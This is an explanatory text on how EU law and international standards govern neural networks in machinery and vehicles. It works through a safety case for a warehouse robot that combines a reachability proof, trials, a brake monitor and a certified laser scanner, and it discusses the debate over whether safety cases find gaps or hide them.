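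The explanatory text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2023) can be used to argue both for and against exempting a frozen network. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network. But the exempt software must also be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programs a network's behaviour in this way. The text also justifies independent assessment by citing opacity and dependence on data, and a network still has both after its weights are frozen.

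The European Commission is preparing a guide that could help, though it won't be legally binding. As of November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group had endorsed four chapters, including one on cybersecurity, but the editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. Until a court or an amendment settles the matter, a manufacturer who puts a frozen network inside a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

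The regulation also sets requirements for the machine itself. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and this applies to every control system, learned or not. If the control system has self-evolving behaviour and is designed for some degree of autonomy, three further duties apply:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow recording of data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
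- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A reachability proof could support the first of these. If the permitted movement space is a marked area of floor, a verifier can try to show that no modelled trajectory leaves it. The regulation doesn't require such a proof, and the manufacturer would still need evidence that the model matches the machine.

Older standards won't fill all the gaps. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were comparing about 670 existing standards with the new law, and the Commission planned to recognise some of them only with restrictions, for example on AI safety. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a maker may need a supplementary certificate if new AI requirements apply to its product.

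### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an independent assessment. These duties were originally going to apply directly to such systems in machinery too, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this.

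Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The same date applies to high-risk systems in products that the AI Act still covers directly. Duties for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems, start on 2 December 2027.

The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. A proof about a network could support a claim of robustness, but the AI Act doesn't specify how a developer must demonstrate robustness.

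The amendment also clarifies that a system used only for convenience, efficiency or another purpose unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules just by describing a navigation network as a way to save time. If a certified scanner stops the robot whenever the network steers it towards someone, the manufacturer has a better argument that the network's failure doesn't endanger anyone, but that argument depends on the scanner covering every way the network could cause harm.

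*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports that the amendment for machinery was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that it leaves workers facing uncertainty until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported emergency braking fails to recognise a person. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

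The Machinery Regulation partly addresses their example before 2028 by requiring records of safety-related decisions from January 2027. But the duty applies to self-evolving systems, so it may not cover a frozen network. The data is also meant only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law, so the rule would give the driver or a safety representative no right to it.

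During the transition, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act to show they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Their objection is fair, since a manufacturer may choose another way to comply.

### Road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars and trucks, which have their own approval rules. Car makers have long used ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. They use ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448 therefore covers the hazard when a camera network mistakes a white trailer for the sky, since no part is broken.

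ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to vehicles that use AI and builds on both standards. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the choice and management of data, testing, and monitoring after release. Developers who follow it also use this evidence to argue that the AI system is safe enough for its role. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO has to review it after a few years.

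UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole of a vehicle that drives itself without relying on a human driver. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that developers have to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment. It also requires developers to measure whether the argument's assumptions still hold after release.

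Neither document sets a pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, or requires a formal proof about a network. A developer can use a proof as one piece of evidence, and the assessors have to judge what it contributes.

### Standards that mention verification

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals directly with formal methods for neural networks. It describes how to choose and apply them, and how to state four kinds of property. For the braking controller, these would be:

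- **Stability.** The command stays within set limits when the distance reading changes slightly.
- **Sensitivity.** A given change in the reading can change the command by only so much.
- **Relevance.** The distance affects the command at least as much as some less important input.
- **Reachability.** A robot that this network drives can't enter a given set of states.

Under the standard, the user decides which properties a robot needs and over what region they must hold. An engineer could follow it correctly and still prove stability only over a region too small to matter. The standard gives manufacturers and assessors a common vocabulary, but no criterion for when a network is safe enough to install.

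Functional safety experts have started to fill that gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three ways of combining AI with safety functions. A network can perform the safety function, a conventional safety function can guard AI-controlled equipment, or engineers can use AI to design the safety function. The warehouse robot with a laser scanner is an example of the second. The technical report describes risks and available methods but imposes no requirements.

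Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would go further by setting requirements for all three uses in Part 1. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the project from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 is intended for use together with existing functional safety standards. A network inside a protective stop would therefore still need to satisfy ISO 13849 or a similar standard. Part 2 will offer guidance, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for it, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

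### A safety case for a warehouse robot

A safety case connects a proof, a set of trials and a monitor by starting with a claim about the robot and dividing it until evidence can support each part. None of these standards combines the three into a single number.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its warehouse robot will injure people by driving into them no more often than its customers have agreed to accept. The robot weighs several hundred kilograms and moves at up to 1 m/s. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance $d$ to whatever is ahead, and a learned controller uses this estimate and the speed $v$ to compute the braking command $u = 2\max(0,\, 1 + v - d)$. The robot also has a certified laser scanner with its own protective stop.

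| Part of the claim | Evidence | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| The controller stops the robot at least 0.4 m from a person | Reachability proof about the modelled robot | The person stands still, the approach starts at least 2 m away, the distance estimate is never more than 0.5 m too high, and the wheels can brake at 2 m/s² |
| The distance estimate is rarely more than 0.5 m too high | 300 independent trial approaches without a larger error | The trials resemble daily use, and customers can accept the remaining error rate |
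| The wheels can brake at 2 m/s² | Runtime monitor that tests the brakes at the start of every aisle | The floor stays equally dry until the next test |
| The robot still stops if the networks fail | Certified scanner and protective stop | The scanner can detect the person early enough, and the wheels can brake at 2 m/s² |

In the earlier worst-case result, the stopping robot stopped about 0.43 m short. The proof in the first row extends that result to every speed up to 1 m/s. It assumes that the robot acts on each estimate without delay, so the manufacturer has to include the real delay in the model or measure it and subtract a margin.

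The 300 trials show, at 95% confidence, that the camera overestimates the distance by more than 0.5 m in fewer than 1% of approaches. If the robot approaches somebody 20 times an hour, that limit still allows about one such error every five hours. Most of these errors wouldn't cause a collision, but the manufacturer can't show that from these trials. To lower the limit to one error in a million hours, testers would need about 60 million approaches without an error.

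The safety argument therefore has to depend mostly on the scanner. If the scanner needs 0.2 s to react and the robot, moving at 1 m/s, then brakes at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.2 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking. A protective field of 0.45 m is then just enough for a person who stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.12 m in the 0.7 s the robot takes to stop, so the field would have to reach 1.57 m for the robot to stop before they meet.

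The table also shows a weakness that the separate pieces of evidence don't: the proof and the protective stop both depend on the wheels being able to brake at 2 m/s². If oil spills in the middle of an aisle after the monitor has tested the brakes, the controller and the scanner can fail together. The manufacturer could test the brakes more often, lower the speed or make the warehouse operator responsible for inspecting the floor. The last option assumes that people will carry out the inspections, which also needs evidence.

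AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build the part of a safety case that concerns the network. Its name stands for "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems", and it has six stages. For the camera network, they might go as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The developers take the 0.5 m limit from the analysis of the whole robot and describe where the network will work.
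2. **Requirements.** They turn this limit into measurable requirements, for instance on the error at different distances and in different lighting.
3. **Data.** They justify that the images include enough people, clothes, loads and lighting conditions.
4. **Learning.** They explain the choice of network and training method, and test the result during development.
5. **Verification.** They check the trained network with data kept from its developers, with formal verification, or with both.
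6. **Deployment.** They test the network on the robot's own computer and plan how the robot will detect and tolerate its errors.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the written argument. AMLAS doesn't set a required error rate or a minimum number of images, because these depend on the robot. It also can't correct mistakes in the earlier analysis of the whole robot. If that analysis overlooked walking pedestrians, the developers can complete all six stages using a limit that doesn't protect those pedestrians.

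### Do safety cases find gaps or hide them?

Safety cases became common in Britain's offshore industry after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators explain how they control their own hazards instead of merely complying with detailed rules. Supporters of safety cases for autonomous systems likewise argue that new robots have hazards no rulebook lists, and that an outsider can check a written argument for gaps, such as the assumption that a pedestrian stands still.

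Critics point to a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the document largely as paperwork.

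Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have safety engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous.

The warehouse example could go wrong this way if the manufacturer deleted the last column of the table. A reader would then see a proof, 300 successful trials, a working monitor and a certified scanner. Each would be real evidence, but together they would look much stronger than they are. The formal proof may make this worse, because a manager who reads "proved" may not ask what the model leaves out.

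The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focused on the main risks, and usable by the people who operate the equipment. Some researchers also want the people who write safety cases to record every serious objection next to the claim it challenges, and to keep it there until evidence resolves it. For the warehouse robot, one such objection would be "oil on the floor defeats both stops".

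The dispute over safety cases rests more on individual accidents than on comparisons of similar systems with and without them. The two sides agree on more than it first seems, because a search for dangers has to be recorded somewhere, and an argument for safety is worth little without that search. This makes the independent assessment in UL 4600 important, because a manufacturer with a delivery date has a reason to keep the list of objections short, while an assessor's job is to find them.

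### Certification by a supplier

Companies that sell robot components have begun to offer their own safety programmes. Nvidia, for example, created its Halos programme for self-driving cars and has since extended it to robots. Halos combines chips, software and an inspection laboratory where Nvidia examines its partners' products. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory.

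Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory is competent to carry out its stated inspections. It doesn't show that a particular robot is safe, and it doesn't remove Nvidia's commercial interest in products that use its chips. A supplier's inspection can't replace assessment by a notified body where the Machinery Regulation requires one.

A buyer should also check what a certificate covers. A SIL 2 certificate for a chip concerns the chip's own design and its ability to detect hardware faults. If the camera network running on the chip overestimates the distance to a person by 2 m, the certified chip will still output the wrong distance. To work out which row of the safety case the certificate supports, and which assumptions still need evidence from somebody else, the buyer of the warehouse robot would need the certificate's scope, the standard and edition the inspectors used, and the versions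 of the hardware, software and network they examined.
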